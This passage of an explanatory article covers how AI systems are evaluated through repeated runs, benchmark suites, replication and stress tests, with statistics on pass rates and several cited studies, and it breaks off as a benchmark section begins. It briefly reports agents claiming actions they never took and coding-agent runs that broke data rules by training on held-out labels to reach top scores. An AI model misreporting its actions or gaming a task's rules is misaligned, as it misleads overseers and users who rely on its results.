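# Repeated trials, benchmarks, replication and stress tests: what each way of evaluating an AI system is for

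## What are the four designs, and what question does each answer?

In an evaluation of an AI system, people give the system a problem, watch what it does and score the result by a fixed rule. Software teams run evaluations to find out whether a change to a product helped. Buyers use them to choose between suppliers, and the European Union's AI Act makes some of a developer's legal duties depend on them. Four designs are common. Evaluators can run a system many times on one problem, run it on many different problems, have another institution repeat the evaluation, or change the conditions on purpose and test again. All four usually produce a percentage, and the percentages look alike, so people can easily use one as evidence for something that nobody tested.

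Consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request by the US standards agency NIST for comments on draft guidance by March 2026. Even basic terms differ from one team to the next.

### The parts of an evaluation

A model is the trained network that produces outputs, which in most current products are text. To do something like issue a refund, the model also needs a scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. This is software that gives the model tools, manages how much of the earlier conversation it sees, and turns its outputs into actions. A system is the model together with its scaffold and settings, as someone would use it. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI developer Anthropic, anyone who tests "an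 agent" is testing the model and scaffold together. The same model may therefore score differently in a different scaffold.

In an invented example, an online shoe shop wants an agent to answer refund requests. It rents a model from an AI company, and the shop's engineers write a scaffold that lets the model look up orders, check a customer's identity, pay out up to $100 and pass a conversation to a human clerk.

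A task is one problem with a starting state and a rule for judging the result. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer writes that the zip on an $80 pair of boots broke after five weeks. The shop takes back unwanted shoes for 30 days and faulty ones for a year, so the agent should check who is writing and then refund $80. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt by the system at one task, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. The judging rule produces the score, which is usually pass or fail for a single run and the share of passes for a whole evaluation.

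The judging rule can go wrong in ways that none of the designs can fix. Anthropic separates the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when there is no reservation in the database. The shop should therefore check the payment records for the $80 and ignore what the agent says about it. The shop also has to decide whether politeness counts. Anthropic's sketch of a refund task combines checks on the ticket, the payment and the identity step with another model's judgment of whether the agent showed empathy. A team may require the agent to pass every check or only to reach a minimum weighted score. An agent that refunds the right amount but is rude would fail under the first rule and could pass under the second.

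### What each design varies

Each design lets one thing vary and holds the rest as still as the testers can manage.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Chance | System, task, conditions, testers | How steady is the system? |
| Benchmark suite | The task | System, scoring rules, conditions, testers | How broad is its competence? |
| Replication | The testers and their equipment | The system and the claim under test | How independent is the result of whoever tested? |
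| Stress test | The conditions of use | System, underlying task, testers | How robust is the performance? |

Repeated trials are many runs of the same system on the same task under the same conditions. The shop gives its agent the broken-zip complaint 100 times and restores the order database to its starting state before each run. The results can still differ, because a language model normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, and one different word early on can lead the agent to skip the rule about faulty goods. If the agent passes 90 of the 100 runs, the next customer with exactly this complaint has roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting a botched answer. The shop learns nothing from these runs about how the agent handles lost parcels.

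A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks, with scoring rules, on which people compare systems. The shop writes 100 different requests (lost parcels, double charges, gifts without a receipt) and runs the agent once on each. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, so the suite should include claims that deserve a refusal. Otherwise, an agent that pays everybody would score very well. A score of 90% means that the agent passed 90 of the tasks. One agent might handle 90 kinds of request every time and fail the other ten every time, while another might handle each of the 100 kinds nine times in ten. Both average 90%, and one run per task is not enough to distinguish them. The difference matters because the shop could send the ten kinds of request that the first agent fails to a clerk, but it has no such remedy for the second agent.

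In a replication, people outside the original team repeat the evaluation. Suppose the shop reports 90% on its suite, and a university laboratory runs the same agent on its own computers with its own staff. If the laboratory also gets 90%, the score probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the shop's servers or on an engineer leaving out bad runs without saying so. How much the agreement shows depends on what the laboratory reused from the shop's evaluation. If the shop's judging rule counts a refund as paid whenever the agent claims to have paid it, a laboratory that reuses the rule will repeat the mistake. A laboratory that writes its own rule from the shop's refund policy may catch the mistake, but if the two scores then disagree, somebody has to work out which of several differences caused it.

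In a stress test, the testers deliberately change the usual conditions to see whether performance holds up. The boots and the correct refund stay the same, but now the payment service times out halfway through, or the customer writes in broken English and mixes in two other complaints. A score of 90% means little without the agent's score under ordinary conditions. It is a tenfold rise in failures for an agent that normally passes 99% of the time, but almost no change for one that normally passes 91%. The 90% also can't be used to predict how often the agent will fail ordinary customers, because the testers chose the conditions to be difficult.

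A stress test runs the same task under usual and altered conditions, so that testers can attribute a drop in the score to the conditions. A suite may also contain misspelled requests, but without this pairing it isn't a stress test. In practice, evaluations often combine designs, for instance by running each of 100 tasks five times, and the analyst then has to separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task.

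### The older vocabulary of measurement

Chemists and engineers faced these questions long before anybody tested an AI system, and they have stricter terms for them. The standard reference is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012), published by a joint committee of international standards and scientific bodies. Metrology is the science of measurement. A successor edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to ballot in April 2026, so some of the wording may change.

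Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. People usually express it as imprecision, using a measure of scatter such as the standard deviation. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated over a short time. Reproducibility is precision when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. Repeated trials therefore measure repeatability, and replication measures reproducibility.

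JCGM places intermediate precision between these two. The procedure and place stay the same, but the measurements cover an extended period in which other things may change. AI teams work under those conditions more often than they may realise. If the shoe shop reruns its suite every Monday for three months while the AI company updates the rented model without telling it, the spread of the twelve or so scores reflects both chance and changes to the model, so it shouldn't be reported as run-to-run variation.

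These words have no meaning until someone lists the conditions. JCGM asks for a statement, as far as practical, of what changed and what did not, and *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies the same requirement to scores in language processing and machine learning. Precision also differs from trueness, which is how close the average of very many measurements is to a reference value. A hundred runs can therefore agree closely and all be wrong if the rule for judging them is faulty.

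The closest concept to a stress test is ruggedness, from analytical chemistry. IUPAC's glossary entry *ruggedness of a measurement procedure* (2021) defines it as a procedure's ability to keep acceptable performance under minor changes in operating conditions, and gives robustness as a synonym. Chemists have not always agreed on the definition. Chromatography Online contrasts the United States Pharmacopeia's definition, which covers different laboratories, analysts and instruments and so describes reproducibility, with one from an international body for harmonising drug regulation, which covers small, deliberate variations in the method. A mild stress test resembles the second. The chemical term doesn't fit the many AI stress tests that make much larger changes, which can extend to customers who forge receipts.

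The terms borrowed from metrology have another limit. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* that these terms describe measurements, not the things measured. When a chemist weighs one sample ten times and gets ten different readings, the scatter is unwanted error from the balance. When the refund agent treats the same complaint in different ways, most of the scatter may come from the agent, and the shop wants to know about it because customers will encounter it too. Low repeatability can therefore be a property of the product. The precision vocabulary also has no close counterpart to a benchmark suite, which is more like a school exam whose questions represent a larger subject.

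### Two words that computer scientists swap

Computer scientists have used "reproducibility" and "replication" each to mean the other. The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, and in 2020 it swapped its definitions of the two terms (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). Under the current definitions, a different team has "reproduced" a result if it used the original authors' materials and "replicated" it if it built everything independently. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep the opposite meanings.

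Other schemes define these terms differently. Belz and colleagues compare several definitions and find them incompatible. In one, a result is "replicable" if the *same* code gives it on different data, whereas ACM's "replicated" requires *new* code. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an earlier review of 34 definitions and interpretations that found no agreed one. Researchers also use "reproducible" more loosely than these definitions do. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers on the subject into eight topics, including the quality of data labels and the upkeep of software over time.

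From here on, replication means a repeat of an evaluation by people outside the team that first ran it, with or without the original code. Reproducibility keeps its meaning from metrology, how close results are when testers, places and equipment differ. This definition of replication groups together repeats that Desai and colleagues rank by how much the second team changes, from rerunning the original experiment to testing the same hypothesis with a new one. They hold that when two repeats conflict, the one that changed more should generally prevail. That seems too strong for AI evaluations. A laboratory that rebuilds the refund agent's scaffold from a written description may get a lower score because it rebuilt the scaffold badly, and its greater independence would be no reason to trust that score.

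### Where the designs sit among kinds of AI evaluation

The four designs do not cover everything called AI evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six paradigms, or families of work that share goals, methods and assumptions. Benchmarking, which includes suites, is by far the largest, with 57% of the papers. Stress tests appear mainly in two other paradigms. In the "evals" paradigm (10%), practitioners look for unsafe behaviour and often attack a system on purpose (red-teaming). The other is test, evaluation, verification and validation (8%), an engineering tradition aimed at bounding how badly a system can behave.

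Exploratory work (14%) tests hypotheses about a system's behaviour, and construct-oriented work (12%) measures its underlying abilities. Both aim to explain the system. Real-world impact studies (3%) measure what happens when people use AI, often in randomised trials. These percentages are a rough guide to how much of each kind researchers produce, because the sample was chosen for variety and recent work, and a few papers count twice.

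Burden and colleagues' scheme has no separate paradigm for repeated trials or replication. They left out reproducibility and statistical rigour, reasoning that these apply to every kind of evaluation. This fits both designs, since a team can repeat its own benchmark, red-teaming exercise or randomised trial, and an outsider can replicate it.

### Relative and absolute decisions

The same survey sorts evaluators' motives into comparison, understanding and assurance. Comparison leads to relative decisions, which depend only on how systems rank against one another. Assurance leads to absolute decisions, which depend on whether a system's score meets a fixed standard. In exams, awarding a prize to the best candidate is a relative decision, while licensing every candidate who is good enough is an absolute one.

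Suppose two refund agents score 90% and 84% on the same suite. If the tasks are easier than real requests, both scores are too high. If they are too high by about the same amount, the first agent is still better and the shop can choose it, but the shop can't conclude that nine in ten real customers will get the right answer. Manheim makes a similar point in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, writing that 90% may be excellent or merely good, and that comparing models gives a noisy indication of their relative capability but little information about their absolute capability. Even the ranking is reliable only when the error affects both systems about equally. Newer models have often seen a test's questions and answers during training, as Manheim notes, which raises their scores relative to those of older models.

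Evaluators therefore need to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends the same scoring criteria for every system. Whether every system should also get the same prompts depends on the aim, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. The guidance also calls for external validity, meaning that test results should hold under real conditions. Relative decisions depend mostly on comparability, while absolute decisions depend on external validity, which is usually harder to achieve.

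### Five levels of decision

Decisions also differ in scope. The narrowest decisions concern a single change, such as whether the shop's engineers should keep their new wording of the instruction about faulty goods. This is mainly a relative decision, because it compares the new version with the old, though many teams also set a minimum score. Anthropic recommends a regression suite, made of tasks the agent already handles, on which the pass rate should stay close to 100%.

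The next level is a decision about one deployment, such as whether the shop should let the agent pay refunds without a clerk watching. This decision is absolute, because the agent's failures affect the shop whether or not a rival product would have made more of them. The choice can also be among systems, as when a retail chain compares three suppliers' agents. That choice is relative if the chain must buy one of them, and partly absolute if it can decline them all.

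The AI company that trained a model decides whether to release it. People will use the model for refunds and for many things the company never tried, and the main question is usually whether the risks stay below some limit. A public rule is broader still, applying to many developers and to models that do not yet exist.

Scope is different from stakes. A self-driving car and a classifier of pet photographs could both be single deployments, but Burden and colleagues say the car's maker needs strong guarantees, while a score on representative pictures may be enough for the classifier.

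In practice, people use the same kind of evidence at nearly every level. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that static benchmarks inform deployment criteria, procurement guidelines and public policy. They argue that even together, benchmarks, leaderboards and audits cannot give assurances about performance in different domains or for different groups of users. The wording of the EU's AI Act adds to the difficulty because, as Burden and colleagues point out, "evaluation" refers both to measuring a model's capabilities and to identifying its risks, and a suite built to measure capabilities may be poor at identifying risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more detailed and, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, requires evaluations to demonstrate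 internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer that tests alone, however large its suite, has no direct evidence of reproducibility in the metrologist's sense, because the testers have never changed.

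## What do repeated runs on one task show?

A developer that tests alone can still measure repeatability by giving the same system the same task many times. The shoe shop did this when it ran its refund agent 100 times on the broken-zip complaint and counted 90 passes. To use this result, the shop needs to know why ten runs failed when nothing had changed, how much the count would differ in another 100 runs, and what decisions the result can support.

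### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each token (a word or a piece of a word) by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe how one different token affects the rest of an agent's run. It can produce a different tool call, the tool then returns something different, and the model reads that result before it writes the next token.

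*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent on the same repair task in Django, a widely used web framework. The agent's reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. In one run, it then proposed to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it proposed to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory, found the right spot and fixed the problem.

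Both runs used temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable token rather than drawing one at random. They still differed because computers round the results of arithmetic. If a machine keeps three digits, 1.00 plus 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The order of addition can therefore change a token's score slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the software takes.

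Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of the sums changes. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lab attributes the problem mainly to changes in the server's load, which change the batch size. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. In the lab's demonstration, as *The Unseen Variable* reports it, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. When the lab used arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. Earlier experiments summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the type and number of graphics chips and the precision of the arithmetic also affect a model's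 outputs and accuracy.

Repeatable arithmetic is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its serving software, compared with 61.5% for the lab's original version. Rounding also affects output when tokens are sampled at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly changes token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely changes those near 0 or 1.

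Other differences between runs come from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memories, time-outs, retries, live databases and the clock. Testers can fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, but a web page may still change between runs. They can also record a tool's outputs and replay them. They have less control over a hosted model, because the company running it may change the build or the routing without notice.

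A model's score can depend heavily on where it is hosted. For *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 on their own machines and got an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100 over five repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The same model scored 60.6 in a single run through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the five repeats.

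How much of this randomness to remove depends on who will use the agent. The shop's customers will reach it through a hosted service at its normal temperature, so a version with the randomness removed would be a different product. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature also did not reliably make scores more consistent.

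### Three ways to count successes

For a single task, pass@1 is the probability that one run succeeds. The natural estimate is the number of successes, c, divided by the number of runs, n, which is 90/100 for the shop. The standard error of this estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability. Using 0.9 for p gives about 3 percentage points, so the true rate for this complaint is probably between about 84% and 96%. With ten runs, the standard error would have been more than 9 points.

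The other two measures consider several runs together. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In the words of Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, pass@k asks "Can retries rescue the task?", while pass^k asks whether success is consistently reproducible. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

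pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while pass@8 is effectively 100%. The same agent can therefore look unreliable under pass^8 and flawless under pass@8. An agent that fails one time in ten will also get through eight demonstrations without a mistake about 43% of the time, so eight successes in a row are weak evidence that it is ready.

Nobody knows p exactly, and putting c/n into these formulas gives answers that are wrong on average. The standard estimators instead take every possible way of choosing k of the n recorded runs and count the share of choices that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

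pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the shop's 90 passes in 100 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 41.7%, close to the 43.0% that an exact rate of 0.9 would give. The estimate becomes very unstable when k is nearly as large as n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that passed 8 runs out of 10. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be about 17%. The formula is right on average, but with ten runs it can only return a few widely spaced values. Seven passes would have given zero, nine 20%, and ten 100%. A team that wants to estimate pass^8 needs far more than ten runs.

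Another mistake is to count each automated test of a piece of code as a separate run. Programmers usually grade one submission with several tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes two agents that each made one attempt and failed, one passing 4 of 10 tests and the other 2 of 5. Treating each test as an attempt gives them pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%.

With more than one task, the order of the calculations matters. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of all runs. Agent A has a 0.6 chance of success on every task, while agent B has a 0.9 chance on half of the tasks and a 0.3 chance on the other half.

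| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^3 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| pass@3 | 93.6% | 82.8% |

For agent B, pass^3 is the average of 0.9³ (0.729) and 0.3³ (0.027). Cubing the overall 60% would give 21.6% for both agents and hide the difference between them. Agent B is better for work that has to go right every time, while agent A is better when the user can try three times and recognise a good answer.

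Consistent answers can still be wrong. An agent that wrongly refuses the broken-zip refund on every run is perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning on patient records, separates cases where repeated runs agree on the right verdict from cases where they agree on a wrong one.

### How far a whole score moves

Researchers often run an agent once on each of several hundred tasks and publish the percentage it solves. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how much that percentage depends on luck. They used SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, with automated tests to judge the repairs. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures into 12 settings and ran each setting ten times over the whole suite, which produced 60,000 recorded runs.

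Within a single setting, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Each score is an average over 500 tasks, so the outcome on any one task is far less certain. A reported rise from 31% to 33%, based on one run for each score, may be due to chance alone.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make results more consistent. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points when the temperature was lowered to 0. Runs did stay identical for longer. For DeepSWE-preview in the same scaffold, the typical pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, but both points are very early in runs this long.

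The ten repeats also show how much retries could matter. DeepSWE-preview, run in the scaffold used for its training, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of only 15.5%, so fewer than half of the successes in a typical run came from tasks it could solve in all five attempts. Devstral-2, a stronger model run in the simpler scaffold, was steadier but still far from deterministic, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

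### How many runs a comparison needs

Testers can check whether one version of a system beats another by running each version n times and comparing the averages. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of sd, each average has a standard error of sd/√n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of sd × √(2/n).

Two conventions fix the rest. In the usual test at the 5% level, testers accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also want to notice a real difference 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For that, the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 × sd × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 × sd²/gap², which people round up:

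runs of each version ≈ 16 × sd² / gap²

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median deviation of 1.5 points. At that spread, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 16 × 2.25/4 = 9 runs of the whole suite for each version, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes 36. Halving the gap always quadruples the number of runs. The formula assumes independent runs with about the same spread in both versions, and it is less accurate when it gives only a handful of runs. The gap should be the smallest one that would change the decision, and it should be chosen before anyone sees the results. Picking a gap afterwards because it looked large makes the required number of runs too small.

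Single tasks with a pass-or-fail result need especially many runs. If the shop hopes new wording will raise the agent's pass rate on the broken-zip complaint from 90% to 95%, the variances of single runs at those rates are 0.09 and 0.0475. With their average, the formula gives about 440 runs of each version. A score with finer gradations can provide more information per run, and the largest study of repeated runs on one task used such a score.

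### One task, 584 runs

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses eight facts about the flight, including the carrier, route and departure time. Each agent had to improve the program and could run 40 counted experiments, with 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 labelled flights from 2006 for checking its progress. The researchers then scored the delivered program on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen.

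The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The starting program scored 0.7148. The data included the actual departure time instead of the scheduled one, so the scores overstate how well anyone could forecast delays. Every agent had the same data, so comparisons between them are unaffected.

The 584 runs came from three studies. The first had 116 runs across six scaffolds and several hosted models, mostly with three runs of each combination. The second paired three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six systems 52 times, for 312 runs. The third ran the same three scaffolds with the larger GLM-5.3, again 52 times each, for 156 runs.

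In the second study's rule-abiding runs, the typical system's score had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest of the six systems' averages. The agents delivered better programs on some runs than on others, and scoring added very little to this run-to-run variation. The sampling error of the million-flight test was about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002 in the cases checked.

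Three runs of each system were therefore a poor basis for ranking. The researchers compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one system with the average of every possible set from another system that used the same model. The system with the lower average over all its rule-abiding runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the comparisons, though for the closest pairs it is uncertain which system is actually weaker. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal systems also does little harm. The results are a bigger problem for published rankings than for a team that just needs a working agent, because every rule-abiding run improved on the starting program, although the smallest improvement was only 0.0007.

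Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained on the labelled 2006 flights that were meant only for checking progress, and five calculated features from the whole batch of flights being scored. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. Excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the gap between the systems' averages. None of the runs had seen the hidden flights, and the extra training data may have produced a real improvement, though the task did not allow its use. The researchers found these runs by tracing how the data moved through every delivered program and reading each suspicious case, so they could have missed a kind of violation they had not thought of.

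**Keeping the best of several runs.** The researchers then calculated what a team would get if it ran an agent several times, rejected any programs that broke the rules and kept the one with the best score on the labelled 2006 flights. The median result on the hidden flights rose from 0.7412 with one run to 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. The extra runs mainly reduced the risk of a poor result. Between one run and ten, the 5th percentile rose by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. The chance of getting at least one program that followed the rules rose from 96.8% with one run to at least 99.88% with three. Three runs cost about $2 at list prices and ten about $8, not counting the work of checking them for violations.

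So three runs are useful for obtaining a good program even though they can't rank the systems, because a team needs only one run to go well and a way to recognise it. Here the team could use the labelled flights, which ordered the programs almost exactly as the hidden flights did. Three runs would help less on a task without such a check. The researchers also devised this policy of keeping the best run after they had scored the runs, so it still needs a test planned in advance.

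**The model upgrade.** Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, with a 95% interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115. The improvement is clear over some 150 runs of each model, yet it is smaller than one run-to-run standard deviation. A team that tried each model once would have seen the smaller one win 28% of the time. The sample-size formula puts this gap beside the others:

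| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Gap in standard deviations | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Best scaffold against worst, GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Best scaffold against worst, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

The gain from the upgrade was 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode, so a figure measured in one scaffold would have been wrong for another. The researchers noticed this pattern in the data but had not set out to test it. They also ran the two models on consecutive days, and something at the hosting service may have changed in between. In the first study, where runs of both models overlapped in time, the gain was similar at 0.0075. At list prices the larger model cost about fifteen times as much.

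Large differences show up even in a few runs. At list prices, three runs through pi on one hosted model cost an average of $0.08 each, while three through Claude Code averaged $1.86. Most of the gap arose because the service could reuse stored input for pi but almost never for Claude Code. Identical runs also varied, with three through Hermes on the same model costing $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

Finally, the researchers retrained all 464 scored programs from the second and third studies and tested them on a million flights from a later year, 2007.

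| Result | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest system | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three runs | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Two-thirds of the improvement was specific to the 2006 flights. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 now did worse than the one the agents had started from. The larger model still led, but detecting its lead would take about 82 runs of each model, and pi's extra benefit from it was no longer clear. More runs on the 2006 flights would never have revealed this, because repetition averages out only the errors that differ between runs, and every run tuned its program to the same year.

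Even a real gain in AUC may not be useful. In the researchers' example, staff can review only some of a million cases a month. If they could review 5,000, a program with an AUC of 0.7471 caught 603 of the cases that mattered, while one with an AUC of 0.7695 caught 562. If they could review 20,000 or more, the program with the higher AUC caught more.

### When the grader is random too

The flight task had a mechanical scorer. When a language model judges the runs instead, repeated trials mix the judge's variation with the agent's. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) repeated an evaluation on LiveMCPBench, a suite of 95 tasks in which agents must find and use software tools. Over 23 repeats of the same configuration, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

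The standard grader calls a language model twice for each task. In the first call, the model writes a list of points that a good answer should cover, and in the second, it checks whether the agent covered them. Both results can vary between runs, so an agent could do the same work twice and be graded against a stricter list the second time. Each repeat reran both the agent and the grader, so the repeats don't show how much of the 18.9-point range came from the grader.

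If the 95 results varied independently, the standard deviation of a score averaging 69.4% could be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if every task were equally uncertain. The observed 5.4 is above this maximum, although with 23 repeats it could be off by about 0.8. This rough calculation suggests that either almost no task had a consistent result across runs, or something, such as trouble at a hosting service, affected many tasks together in some runs.

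Testers can check how much the grader itself varies by saving the agent's runs and grading each one several times. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* for 108 professional tasks graded by ordinary code. Each saved output received the same verdict all five times, so any variation in those tasks' scores comes from the agent and its surroundings. But repeated grading can't correct a grader that is consistently wrong. On LiveMCPBench, human experts rejected the official verdict in 29 of the 95 runs they checked.

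### Where the variation sits

An average deviation does not show which tasks vary between runs. The repeated runs in *AgentLens* used 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and a rude one, making 32 cases. Over five repeats, the overall score barely changed, but only 15 cases passed their automated checks every time. One failed every time, and the other 16 had mixed results. Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", although half the cases had mixed results. Changes in the results of these checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, far more than any of the ratings by language-model judges.

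Sediqin and colleagues provide better evidence that variation is concentrated in a minority of tasks. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from a suite called Agents' Last Exam, and results on about a quarter of the tasks varied between passing, partial success and failure. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that varied in this way. The tasks with steady results were largely ones the agent could not do, and of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 all five times.

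The share of unstable tasks is also hard to estimate. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 50 tasks drawn at random from the same 87, 23 (46%) were unstable, while the earlier result would have predicted about 13 (26%). Five runs are few for detecting instability, because a task with a 90% success rate passes all five 59% of the time and so looks stable.

The problem persists with more capable models. The same team examined public results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a suite of command-line tasks, from five systems built on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They treated the earliest of each system's five runs as the recorded one. Of the 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same system failed in at least one of its other four runs.

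### From one task to a decision

With enough runs of the broken-zip complaint, the shop can estimate how often its agent will fail on it and whether a change of wording made a difference. It can also work out how much a retry would help. If software could recognise every bad answer before any money moved, and failures were independent, one retry would raise the success rate from 90% to 99%. A retry can't help once the agent has paid the wrong person, and it helps much less if the same misunderstanding causes most of the failures. The shop can check for a shared cause by rerunning the cases that failed.

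Its 100 runs give only a little information about reliability in the wider sense. Milletarì and Kundu cite Rabanser and colleagues, who count consistency as one part of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety. The runs also cover only one kind of request. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three-quarters of requests are of the harder kind, its overall rate is 35%. A tester who ran either task a million times would know that task's rate almost perfectly, but as an estimate of the overall rate it would be off by 15 points for the harder task or 45 for the easier one.

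## What does a score on many tasks show?

The shoe shop wrote 100 different requests for its suite because its customers complain about much more than broken zips. The suite samples the range of work the shop's agent will face. It also lets the shop compare several agents on the same requests under the same scoring rules, which is closer to the original sense of "benchmark". Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a fixed surface and measured other heights from it, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). In AI, the suite is the fixed mark against which systems are compared. Two early suites for language models, BIG-bench and HELM, tried to cover as many kinds of task as possible, while later ones such as SWE-bench Verified concentrate on one kind of work.

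### Two kinds of accuracy

What a score on a 20-word spelling test shows depends on how the teacher chose the words. If the teacher set them as homework, the score shows whether the pupil learned the list. If the teacher picked them at random from a dictionary, the score gives a rough idea of how many other words the pupil can spell.

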